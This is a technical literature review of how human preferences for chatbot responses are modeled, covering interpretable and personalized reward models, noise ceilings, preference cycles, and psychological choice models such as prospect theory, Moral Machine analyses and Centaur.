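Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied an older technique, principal component analysis, to about 550,000 differences between the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses. The technique finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each of these directions, called components, can serve as a reward that scores a response by how far its embedding extends in that direction. The analysis doesn't determine which end of a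 component indicates a better response, so they tried both.

With embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, the first component alone ranked 86.9% of the pairs in RewardBench correctly, compared with 86.2% for a linear layer trained on the same comparisons. With a smaller Gemma reward model, the figures were 73.5% and 73.3%. Later components were more specialized. One of Gemma's was right on 96% of comparisons about humor, compared with 69% for the trained layer, and another reached 88% on linguistic creativity and 82% on storytelling. The later components' scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of 100 candidates on a small test. But if all 100 had guessed at random, the best would be expected to score only about 64% on a test of this size, so luck can't explain these scores.

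The components mainly describe how responses differ, much like the features of the sparse autoencoder before the regression, so they don't show that preferences have one main dimension. They depend little on people's choices. If a labeler had chosen the other response, the difference $z$ would become $-z$, but the product $zz^\top$, from which the analysis calculates variation, would stay the same. The choices affect the components only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. The embeddings also came from trained reward models, in which responses probably differ most along the direction that the network scores.

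Luo, Yang and colleagues also argue from theory that a trained reward should resemble a leading component. They approximate $1-\sigma(x)$ by $\tfrac12 + cx$ and conclude that the best reward direction is a principal component. However, $c$ is −1/4, and with a negative $c$ the approximation favors the direction of least variation, so only the experimental results support the method.

Those results are only partly specific to principal components. With five example comparisons for each new criterion, such as humor or scientific rigor, a weighted combination of 100 candidates (50 components and their opposites) raised the Gemma model's average accuracy from 71% to 90%. The same procedure with random directions reached 85%. The gains leveled off at around 100 candidates. Predictions for ordinary chat relied mostly on the first few components, while the weights for safety were spread much more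 evenly.

Principal components are also hard to name. When Movva and colleagues used them instead of the autoencoder's features, only a quarter as many passed the naming test.

### Reward models with hundreds of active features

Other interpretable reward models use many more features. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) used 256 directions selected from a sparse autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9B. Half were active more often in preferred responses and half in rejected ones. A small network given only a response's projections onto these directions ranked 94.4% of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF correctly, compared with 94.7% for a network given the whole hidden state. Accuracy fell with fewer directions.

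The number 256 is weak evidence about how complicated preferences are, though, because randomly chosen directions gave 93.0%. Information about whether a response is safe seems to be spread so widely through the hidden state that almost any large sample of directions captures it.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their largest version is based on the first half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each response, 192 of its 65,536 features are active, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. One feature with a strongly negative weight responds to harmful advice, such as how to steal credit card details, and one with a positive weight responds to passages about privacy and respect.

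This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 of Skywork-Llama-8B, a standard reward model. Replacing the learned dictionary with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features contribute something. The researchers chose the dictionary's size in advance, and a smaller one might have worked nearly as well. Still, the test includes mathematics and factual accuracy, which may require more features than the conversations Movva and colleagues studied.

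### What the datasets cannot show

Comparisons can reveal a preference only if the two responses differ in the relevant way. Movva and colleagues call such differences measurable preferences, which depend heavily on how researchers generate the responses. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instructions, but PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four answers with diverse values. PRISM's features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with a topic, while Community Alignment's features concern content, such as whether a response recommends a luxury or budget option. If both responses in every pair were honest, honesty would not appear in the features or the regression, however much people cared about it.

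Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and programming. They expected correctness to dominate people's choices on these questions, and text embeddings are unlikely to represent it. This is reasonable for a study of subjective preferences, but it removes the cases where a short list of features would be most misleading. "Is correct" would be only one feature on the list, but a network must be able to check proofs, programs and historical claims to score it.

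Even a feature with a clear name may stand for something more complicated. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disfavor responses that emphasize sustainability, although 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt in these examples. For instance, one response suggested renting or thrift shopping to someone who had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The annotators were probably penalizing irrelevance, which depends on the prompt as well as the response, but the autoencoder received only the responses. On HH-RLHF, adding interactions between prompt and response to the full embedding raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

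The lists are not complete either. Inverse Constitutional AI, a rival method, uses a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features from each method into one regression. Of the rival method's 50 principles, 21 had a significant effect, so they captured something that Movva and colleagues' ten features for the same dataset had missed.

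### How much of the rest is noise?

The 32 features reach an AUC of 0.672, but no model could reach 1 if people choose partly at random. The reward model reached 0.766 on choices it had not seen in training, so the gap between the two scores must reflect real regularities that the features miss. The remaining gap between 0.766 and 1 is a mix of noise and undiscovered detail. On Community Alignment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as the one with 3 billion (68.7% of choices correct versus 68.6%). That could mean that little predictable signal remains, or that both models need more data to find it.

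One way to estimate how accurately people's choices can be predicted is to ask them the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who repeated their judgments after three days favored the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally found one response much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better.

Suppose someone chooses answer A over answer B with probability $p$ each time they judge the pair. Two judgments then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The best predictor always picks the more likely choice, so it is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If all pairs are equally difficult, 68% agreement means that people make the more likely choice 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and the ceiling on accuracy is also 80%. But the same agreement could arise if people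 were certain about 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, and the ceiling would then be 68%. Every other mixture of easy and difficult pairs gives a ceiling between these two.

The reward models' 69% on Community Alignment could therefore be close to the highest possible accuracy or about 11 points below it. The highest possible AUC would be about 0.80 in both cases, and up to about 0.85 if the difficulty of pairs varied more evenly. With a maximum in that range, the 32 features would capture 50% to 58% of the predictable signal instead of 67%.

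This estimate is rough because it takes figures from ten people judging how a chatbot should use its memories of them and applies those figures to very different datasets. The participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a disagreement, so a forced choice would probably have given a higher figure. The ceiling must also vary between datasets. The reward model already reached 0.833 on Reddit, where votes combine many readers' opinions and the researchers kept only comparisons in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

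How consistently a person repeats their own choices also limits accuracy only for a predictor that knows whose choice it is predicting. A predictor that gives each answer a single score for everyone has a lower limit if people differ from one another. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports of similar quality and initially agreed 63% of the time. Agreement is higher when the question has an objectively correct answer. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) had three people label 100 comparisons of this kind. All three gave the same label on 70 and three different labels on 5, so pairs of them agreed about 78% of the time on average.

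On 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), different language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the agreement between human annotators. Datasets with machine-made labels may therefore make human preferences look simpler than they are. One such dataset, UltraFeedback, supplied part of the data for the principal components.

Models also do worse where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between human scores and those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.43 on 500 pairs, but 0.25 on the 60% of pairs that divided annotators most. Some decline is unavoidable, because the average of divided opinions is usually close to neutral, which leaves little to predict. The models may also be missing details that matter in close cases, but the correlations alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

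Disagreement isn't always random, either. After the annotators in *DeepResearch RewardBench* discussed their rankings, agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. Some may have deferred to their colleagues, but others probably noticed a strength or an error they had missed. If a reward model were trained on the first rankings, those oversights would look like noise in its training data, even though a careful reader could have predicted the revised judgments.

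## Do people's disagreements fit into a few dimensions, or into one score?

If people differed in only a few ways, a personalized reward model would need little data about each person. The number of ways people differ is separate from the number of features they care about. People could care about hundreds of features and agree on nearly all of them, or disagree completely about which of only two features matters more.

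### A few weights for each person

Low-rank personalization learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's comparisons and gives each person a short list of weights for combining them. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the reward of person $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{uK}R_K(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the basis rewards $R_1$ to $R_K$, and each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose one basis reward favors brevity and another favors detail. Response A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for detail, while response B scores 0 for brevity and 1 for detail. Someone with weights of 0.7 on brevity and 0.3 on detail gives A a reward of 1.4 and B a reward of 0.3, and so prefers A 75% of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 on brevity and 0.8 on detail prefers A 40% of the time.

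A small $K$ limits how people can differ from one another, but each basis reward can still be a complicated function of the text.

To adapt the model to a new person, developers keep the basis rewards fixed and fit only the weights to that person's comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same model but allows negative weights. Fitting a new person is then a logistic regression with one coefficient per basis reward, which is reliable even with little data.

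Personalization can help most when opinion is evenly divided. If 51% of people always prefer one answer and 49% always prefer the other, a model that ignores who is asking can satisfy at most 51% of them, while a personalized model could satisfy everyone.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible sets of preferences. With ten comparisons from a new person, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices, and it adapted well with 30. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same person did not improve its predictions. A likely reason is that when some people like adverbs and others dislike them, the effects largely cancel in pooled data, so training does little to make the network represent adverbs.

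Their theory also favors recruiting many people over collecting many comparisons from each. With $m$ people and $n$ comparisons per person, the main term in their bound on the gap between training loss and true loss is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $W$ measures how much the loss varies among one person's comparisons and $B$ how much the average loss varies from person to person. More comparisons per person reduce only the contribution of $W$. If $W$ and $B$ are equal, 10,000 people who each judge one pair give a bound about seven times smaller than 100 people who each judge 100 pairs. A new person's own weights still have to come from that person's comparisons, however.

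None of these tests involved individual people. In a more realistic experiment, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as stand-ins for people and adapted to each one with 50 comparisons. The personalized model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. But they kept only the comparisons on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, and personalization can help little on the rest.

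### A test on real people

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured how much personal weights contribute when the choices come from real people. They split each person's weights into a population term $\bar w$ and a personal term $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e$ is an embedding of 4,096 numbers from a Skywork reward model, and the matrix $V$ turns it into $K$ basis rewards. Weights can be negative, so one basis reward can describe both people who like something and people who dislike it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one score for everyone, so it is easy to see what the personal terms add.

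For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The original Skywork model predicted 64% of held-out choices, and the new model predicted 67%. Removing the personal terms changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the whole gain of 3 points came from the population term. The result was similar for every $K$ from 1 to 20. The personal terms also didn't help without the penalty that keeps them small, or among the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons.

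They then fitted the shared part of the model to 140 people and adapted it to the other 60.

| Comparisons from each new person | Population term only | With a personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Most of these differences are within or close to the variation between runs, but the personal term didn't improve the results in any case. With only a few comparisons, it probably fitted noise.

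PRISM has more people (1,029) but far fewer comparisons per person. The population term raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and adding personal terms again gave no reliable further improvement. On both datasets, weights fitted to one person predicted that person's choices about as well as weights fitted to someone else chosen at random.

These findings conflict with the high accuracies that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues trace the difference to a bug in LoRe's released code, which supplied each preferred response as plain text and the rejected ones as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting the bug lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model's. Private correspondence with the LoRe team indicated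 that the bug had affected the published figures.

LoRe was 3 percentage points less accurate than the original Skywork model in the corrected comparison on Community Alignment. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorized the training data. With a single basis reward, which limited its capacity to memorize, it nearly matched Skywork.

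### Could the test have missed real differences?

Personal terms could fail because people hardly differ or because the method can't detect their differences. To test the second explanation, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with different tastes, whose preferences conflicted on 37% of the response pairs. One set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while personal weights predicted 91%.

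They also added an artificial disagreement to the real PRISM embeddings. They chose one direction, removed any existing preference along it, and made one group of people favor it and another oppose it. With only 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough data to detect a disagreement of this kind.

The planted disagreement was very strong, though, at half the typical length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. If that difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, each direction would account for 1/64 of its length, and the planted signal would be 32 times as large as that. The test would probably have detected two sharply opposed camps, but it could have missed milder disagreements or ones that the embedding represents differently.

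There is also direct evidence that the population term captures something people share. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment participants into two groups and fitted a population term to each. Scores from the two fits correlated at 0.92, and the first group's fit predicted the second group's choices almost as well as the second group's own fit did (67.0% versus 67.2%). The fitted directions were less alike, with a cosine of 0.37, so many directions in an embedding can evidently represent nearly the same preferences.

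The preferences that the groups shared were partly specific to the dataset. The population term from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than the original Skywork model's 63.6%. These shared preferences are also hard to name. The Community Alignment direction aligned weakly with concepts such as confidence, helpfulness and formatting, but the directions for these concepts depended on which language model had written the example texts. For repetition, texts from two language models gave partly opposite directions.

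### Why do other studies find a gain?

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, report much better results with about 900 people who judged moral dilemmas or chose films. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. Wojtowicz and colleagues then found a direction in an embedding for each dimension. Among participants who gave no feedback beyond their choices, a personal model based on these directions predicted held-out choices more accurately than one based on ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Each participant made only 20 choices.

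The result shows that a suitable set of ten dimensions makes it easier to learn one person's preferences. But both models had personal weights, so the comparison doesn't rule out that one set of weights for everyone would have predicted the choices just as well. The names weren't essential for accuracy, because the first ten principal components of the embeddings did about as well for films and only somewhat worse for dilemmas.

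Movva and colleagues also used Community Alignment to compare personal weights with shared ones. They found that people disagreed most, by far, about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this one feature raised the AUC by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations. The gain came sooner when the responses in those conversations differed strongly in format.

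Part of this gain may come from a difference between two groups of annotators rather than between individuals. Movva and colleagues fitted the shared weights to the less active half of the annotators and tested personalization on the more active half. If active annotators as a group care less about lists, for example, personal weights would also correct for that group difference.

Evidence from PRISM suggests that individual differences in preference are real but hard to use for prediction. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 responses. People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to several features, especially length. But with a median of six conversations per person, the estimates of these weights were too uncertain to help prediction much. The best use of personal information improved the prediction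 of held-out choices by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a stronger model of shared preferences. Chen and colleagues also describe PRISM-X, a follow-up that recruited 530 of the participants again two years later and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's data.

By a rough calculation, estimating one person's weight for a feature takes tens of comparisons, even for the features that divide people most. In logistic regression, the standard error of a standardized feature's weight is at best about $2/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ comparisons. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, the weight for paragraphs had a standard deviation of 0.42 across people, and reducing the standard error to that level takes at least 23 comparisons or so. The next most divisive feature had a standard deviation of 0.22, which takes about 83. With fewer comparisons, the error in someone's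 estimated weight is typically larger than their true difference from the average, unless the method pulls the estimate strongly toward the average.

This explains much of the result for PRISM and for new people with 5 or 10 comparisons. It doesn't fully explain why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit for established participants in Community Alignment. They trained on about 60% of the data, or roughly 135 comparisons for a typical person, which should be enough to estimate a weight for list formatting. Perhaps their basis rewards, which they learned from all the comparisons together, did not isolate list formatting. They could test this by making list formatting one of the basis rewards and fitting only its weight for each person.

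### Asking people what they want

If people's weights are hard to infer from their choices, asking them may be easier. PRISM's participants rated how important qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy were to them before they talked to any chatbot. Chen and colleagues checked whether people who valued a quality more also gave higher ratings to responses that showed it. They found almost no relationship when they used simple measurements of the text. The relationship was roughly ten times as strong when they instead used other participants' judgments of how well each chatbot did on that quality.

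People's statements were therefore informative, but the text measurements were often poor. The measure for factual accuracy counted numbers and capitalized words, which had little to do with whether people found a response factual. A personalized reward model that uses stated priorities still needs a good way to recognize each quality in a new response.

Specific requests were easier to connect to behavior. On average, participants rated an answer 5.6 points higher out of 100 when it was one standard deviation longer. This preference was weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. It fell by about 0.8 points for a person who asked for brevity one standard deviation more often than average. That person would still tend to favor the longer answer, so knowing about the difference would change few predictions. The estimated preference is near zero or slightly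 in favor of brevity only for someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations.

Personal weights change a prediction only when they reverse the order of two responses, which also helps to reconcile the studies. Eldagla and colleagues' planted groups had opposite preferences, so personal weights produced a large gain. For paragraphs, a minority of people have the opposite preference to the majority, and the gain is small. Most of the other differences seem to be in how strongly people hold a preference they share with the majority.

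After each choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed some participants what the model would infer about them and let them remove wrong inferences. For moral dilemmas, this raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over a model that used only choices. For films it made no reliable difference (−0.7 points), yet participants preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their feedback. People's approval of a description is therefore an unreliable test of how well it predicts their choices. When participants instead rated how much they liked each quality on a five-point scale, accuracy improved by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

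### When no single score fits

Developers often want one reward model for everyone, but even when each person's preferences are perfectly consistent, no single score can be guaranteed to fit their pooled comparisons. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as follows.

| Group | Ranking | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
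| 2 | B, C, A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | C, A, B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If everyone always chooses the response they rank higher, A beats B two times in three, because groups 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C, and C beats A, at the same rate. This is a preference cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. It arises even though each group has its own consistent score.

The disagreement still has only two dimensions. Group 3's rewards are the negative of the sum of group 1's and group 2's, so two basis rewards, with positive or negative weights, can represent everyone. Preferences may therefore fit into a few dimensions even when one score cannot represent them.

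Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle with the same probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins two times in three must have a reward $\log 2$ higher than its rival's, so the cycle requires

$$r_A - r_B = r_B - r_C = r_C - r_A = \log 2$$

The three differences on the left must add up to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. But to match the pooled choices, they would have to add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08. The best compromise is to give all three responses the same reward and predict a 50% chance for every pair. If a reward model ranks the responses instead, it predicts two of the three pairs correctly two thirds of the time and the remaining pair one third of the time. Its overall accuracy is 56%, while a predictor that could represent the cycle would reach 67%.

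### Would a richer embedding help?

Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\right]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the true probability that one response beats another, $\tilde p$ is its average over all pairs with the same embeddings, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the reward model's prediction. The first term is the embedding loss from treating different responses as identical. The second is the agreement cost from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score.

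In the paper's example, two yes-or-no features describe each response. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. An embedding that records only the first feature can't distinguish A from C. Since B loses to A as often as it beats C, it appears to win half of its comparisons with the merged pair. Equal scores match that rate, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison, because the true probabilities are two thirds and one third instead of one half. Recording both features eliminates the embedding loss but reveals the cycle, which raises the agreement cost to 0.057.

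The richer embedding therefore changes the source of the loss but not the total. Dong and colleagues prove that, as embeddings become more detailed, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude that very small and very large embeddings can both be worse than medium-sized ones.

They tested this on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). In each case, increasing the dimension lowered the embedding loss and raised the agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, although they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

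If each larger embedding keeps all the information in the smaller ones, as the researchers' theory assumes, a reward model can always ignore the additional detail, so the best achievable total on the same data can't rise with the dimension. For standard reward models, the reported increase must then come from how the researchers fitted or measured the scores, for instance because gradient descent stopped before reaching the best fit. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards over responses that the embedding couldn't distinguish, which doesn't guarantee that the total falls as the dimension grows. A larger embedding can also do worse on new comparisons because the model memorizes noise, but this is ordinary overfitting and doesn't require cycles.

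The safer conclusion is that using a single score limits how closely a model can match people's choices, even with a better embedding. How much this matters depends on how common and how strong cycles are in the pooled choices.

### Hidden context

A single score can be misleading even when preferences don't form a cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), whose work Dong and colleagues summarize, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the labeler's identity or the criterion the labeler was applying.

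Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 points of reward and 40% prefer B by 10 points. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 57% of the pooled comparisons and receives the higher score, but B's average reward is 2.2 points higher. Because comparisons reveal little about how strong a clear preference is, the minority's stronger feelings barely count. This would be a serious problem if most people found A slightly more useful but some found it harmful.

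Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third. Suppose three people in five rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the reward model ranks B above A, but it would rank A above B if C were left out. So the scores can change when developers change which responses they include in the comparisons, even if nobody's preferences change.

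Distributional preference learning predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign to developers that a response pleases some people and displeases others, or that it does well on one criterion and badly on another. The range doesn't show who holds which view.

### Models without a single score

A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, without scoring each separately. Dong and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on general preference models of this kind. Such a model can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. With the same embedding, it can remove at most the error caused by scoring responses separately, because it can't recover distinctions that the embedding has lost.

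A cycle has no best response, so optimizing a policy then requires a different objective. Dong and colleagues also cite Munos and colleagues (2024), who look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example with three groups, this policy gives each of the three responses one third of the time. Against A, it ties when it also gives A, wins two thirds of the time when it gives C, and wins one third of the time when it gives B, which averages to one half. A policy that always gave A would lose to C two thirds of the time.

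Such a policy is a fair compromise between the groups, but everyone receives their least favorite response a third of the time. Personal rewards could give everyone their favorite. In this idealized case, one or two comparisons would identify a person's group. Anyone who chooses B over A belongs to group 2, and comparing B with C separates the other two groups. Real users are much harder to place, because their choices are noisy and their preferences are seldom so clearly opposed.

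## What do experiments on human choice and moral judgment show about structure?

No agreed theory explains why people prefer one chatbot answer to another, so it is hard to tell whether the choices that 32 features fail to predict are noise or undiscovered structure. Psychologists have studied simpler choices for decades, and for some of them they have explicit theories, very large datasets and neural networks trained on the same data. This lets them measure how much a short formula leaves out.

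### Choices between gambles

Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain, or 4 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value (3.2 points), but many people take the 3 points. Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that a payoff $x$ has a subjective value $u(x)$, which usually grows more slowly than the payoff itself. If $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the certain payoff is worth 1.73 and the gamble 1.6. Prospect theory also replaces each probability $p$ with a subjective weight $w(p)$, so that the value of a gamble is

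$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,w(p_i)$$

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained neural networks to find the best formulas for $u$ and $w$, rather than proposing formulas themselves, and kept the rest of each theory fixed. They then relaxed the theories' constraints step by step. One network could combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but still valued each gamble separately. The least constrained network received both gambles together and predicted the choice directly.

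| Model | New problems where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned $u$ | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned $u$ and $w$ | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Models designed by researchers tended to beat the flexible networks when the data covered only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, but the networks did better with the full dataset. The learned utility function needed about a quarter of the data to outperform every published formula, and its shape was close to what theorists had proposed. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories too simple.

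The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other. A payoff of 20 points may seem large next to 5 and small next to 100. Further tests showed that the payoffs of the competing gamble mattered most, while its probabilities added little. This matters for reward models because they score each response separately, as the more restricted networks do with gambles. For gambles, that restriction worsens predictions by at most about 2.5 percentage points, since prospect theory also values gambles separately and performs within about 2.5 points of the unconstrained network.

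Peterson and colleagues used these findings to build a compact model called the mixture of theories. It has two utility functions, one of which makes losses count more than gains, and two weighting functions, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two networks decide how to blend these functions for each pair of gambles, and the largest and smallest payoffs are among the best predictors of the blend. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model predicts a fixed chance of choosing the worse one. When trained on all the data, the model predicted choices nearly as well as the unconstrained network, and it did better when trained on less. The model as a whole is still not simple, because it needs networks to blend its simple functions.

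### Using a network to find missing moral rules

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed 15.2 million of these decisions, each between two groups of pedestrians. Its starting formula gave each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, a fixed utility and added these up for each group. It subtracted a penalty if saving the group required the car to swerve, and another if the group was crossing illegally. This formula predicted 75.6% of new decisions, and a neural network predicted 76.8%.

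Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the formula lacked by comparing its predictions with the network's. Researchers would normally compare them with people's actual choices and examine the biggest errors, but in a dataset this large those errors are often flukes. In the most extreme case, 99% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, while only 11% to 26% had chosen to kill the humans in 44 very similar dilemmas. The network predicted 17% for this dilemma, close to the formula's 12%, so the formula did not need correcting there.

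The formula and the network disagreed most when a car was heading toward a person who was crossing illegally and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. The two penalties together outweighed the difference in utility between the person and the animal, so the formula often predicted that people would save the animal, but most people saved the person. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule favoring humans over animals, along with similar rules for age, sex and other contrasts, and repeated the comparison. After four rounds, the formula also predicted 76.8% of decisions.

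Some of the later rules combined several considerations. In the original formula, adding a woman to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman changes nothing, because her utility cancels out. But adding her changed people's choices if the girl's side was crossing illegally. People penalized a child and an adult who crossed illegally together more than a child who did so alone, perhaps because they didn't hold the child responsible. In a new experiment, Agrawal and colleagues found a significant difference in three of the four cases where they had predicted one.

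The network had learned such distinctions from 42 raw inputs, most of which recorded the characters on each side. No input encoded whether a dilemma set humans against animals. When the researchers added this and similar contrasts as inputs, the network improved on small datasets but not on large ones. With enough data, it could construct these features itself.

Nobody knows how much the final formula still misses. A table of the most common choice for each dilemma predicts 80.4% of decisions correctly, but this overestimates the noise ceiling because the table is built from the same decisions it predicts. For example, it is always right about a dilemma that only one person judged. The real limit must lie between 76.8% and 80.4%.

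Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a missing rule matters. The third round of changes left accuracy at 76.4%, although the new rules improved the predicted probabilities. In new experiments, Agrawal and colleagues confirmed several patterns, including that people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. A car trained on these choices would learn this pattern too, whether or not the participants would endorse it as a policy for cars.

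### Transfer across experiments

The gamble and pedestrian models each cover a single task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a single model that predicts choices in many experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then made Centaur by training a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama on the participants' responses. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

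| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialized psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The second test replaced the spaceships of the original story with magic carpets. The third was closer to the training data than it appears, because Psych-101 includes similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic test was the most distant from the training data. Centaur also outperformed Llama on Moral Machine dilemmas, which were not in Psych-101 either.

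In one case Binz and colleagues reduced what Centaur had learned to a short formula. Participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated as good or bad. Some theories assume that people choose the product with more good ratings, and others that they follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently. A blend of the two rules fit the choices as well as Centaur did. This blend is mathematically a weighted sum of the ratings, although Binz and colleagues contrast it with that strategy. When the two rules are blended equally, the four experts receive weights of 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56, from most to least reliable. A single linear score therefore fits each participant's choices, with one number for how strongly the person favors the better experts and another for how noisy their choices are.

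### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in each participant's earlier choices. In their tests, Centaur outperformed specialized models even without a description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialized models when the earlier choices were removed.

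Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur ignored the command and still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did on all four tasks. When the text contained only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. But the text with the command still showed participants disregarding it, so a good predictor of their behavior should have disregarded it too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every case.

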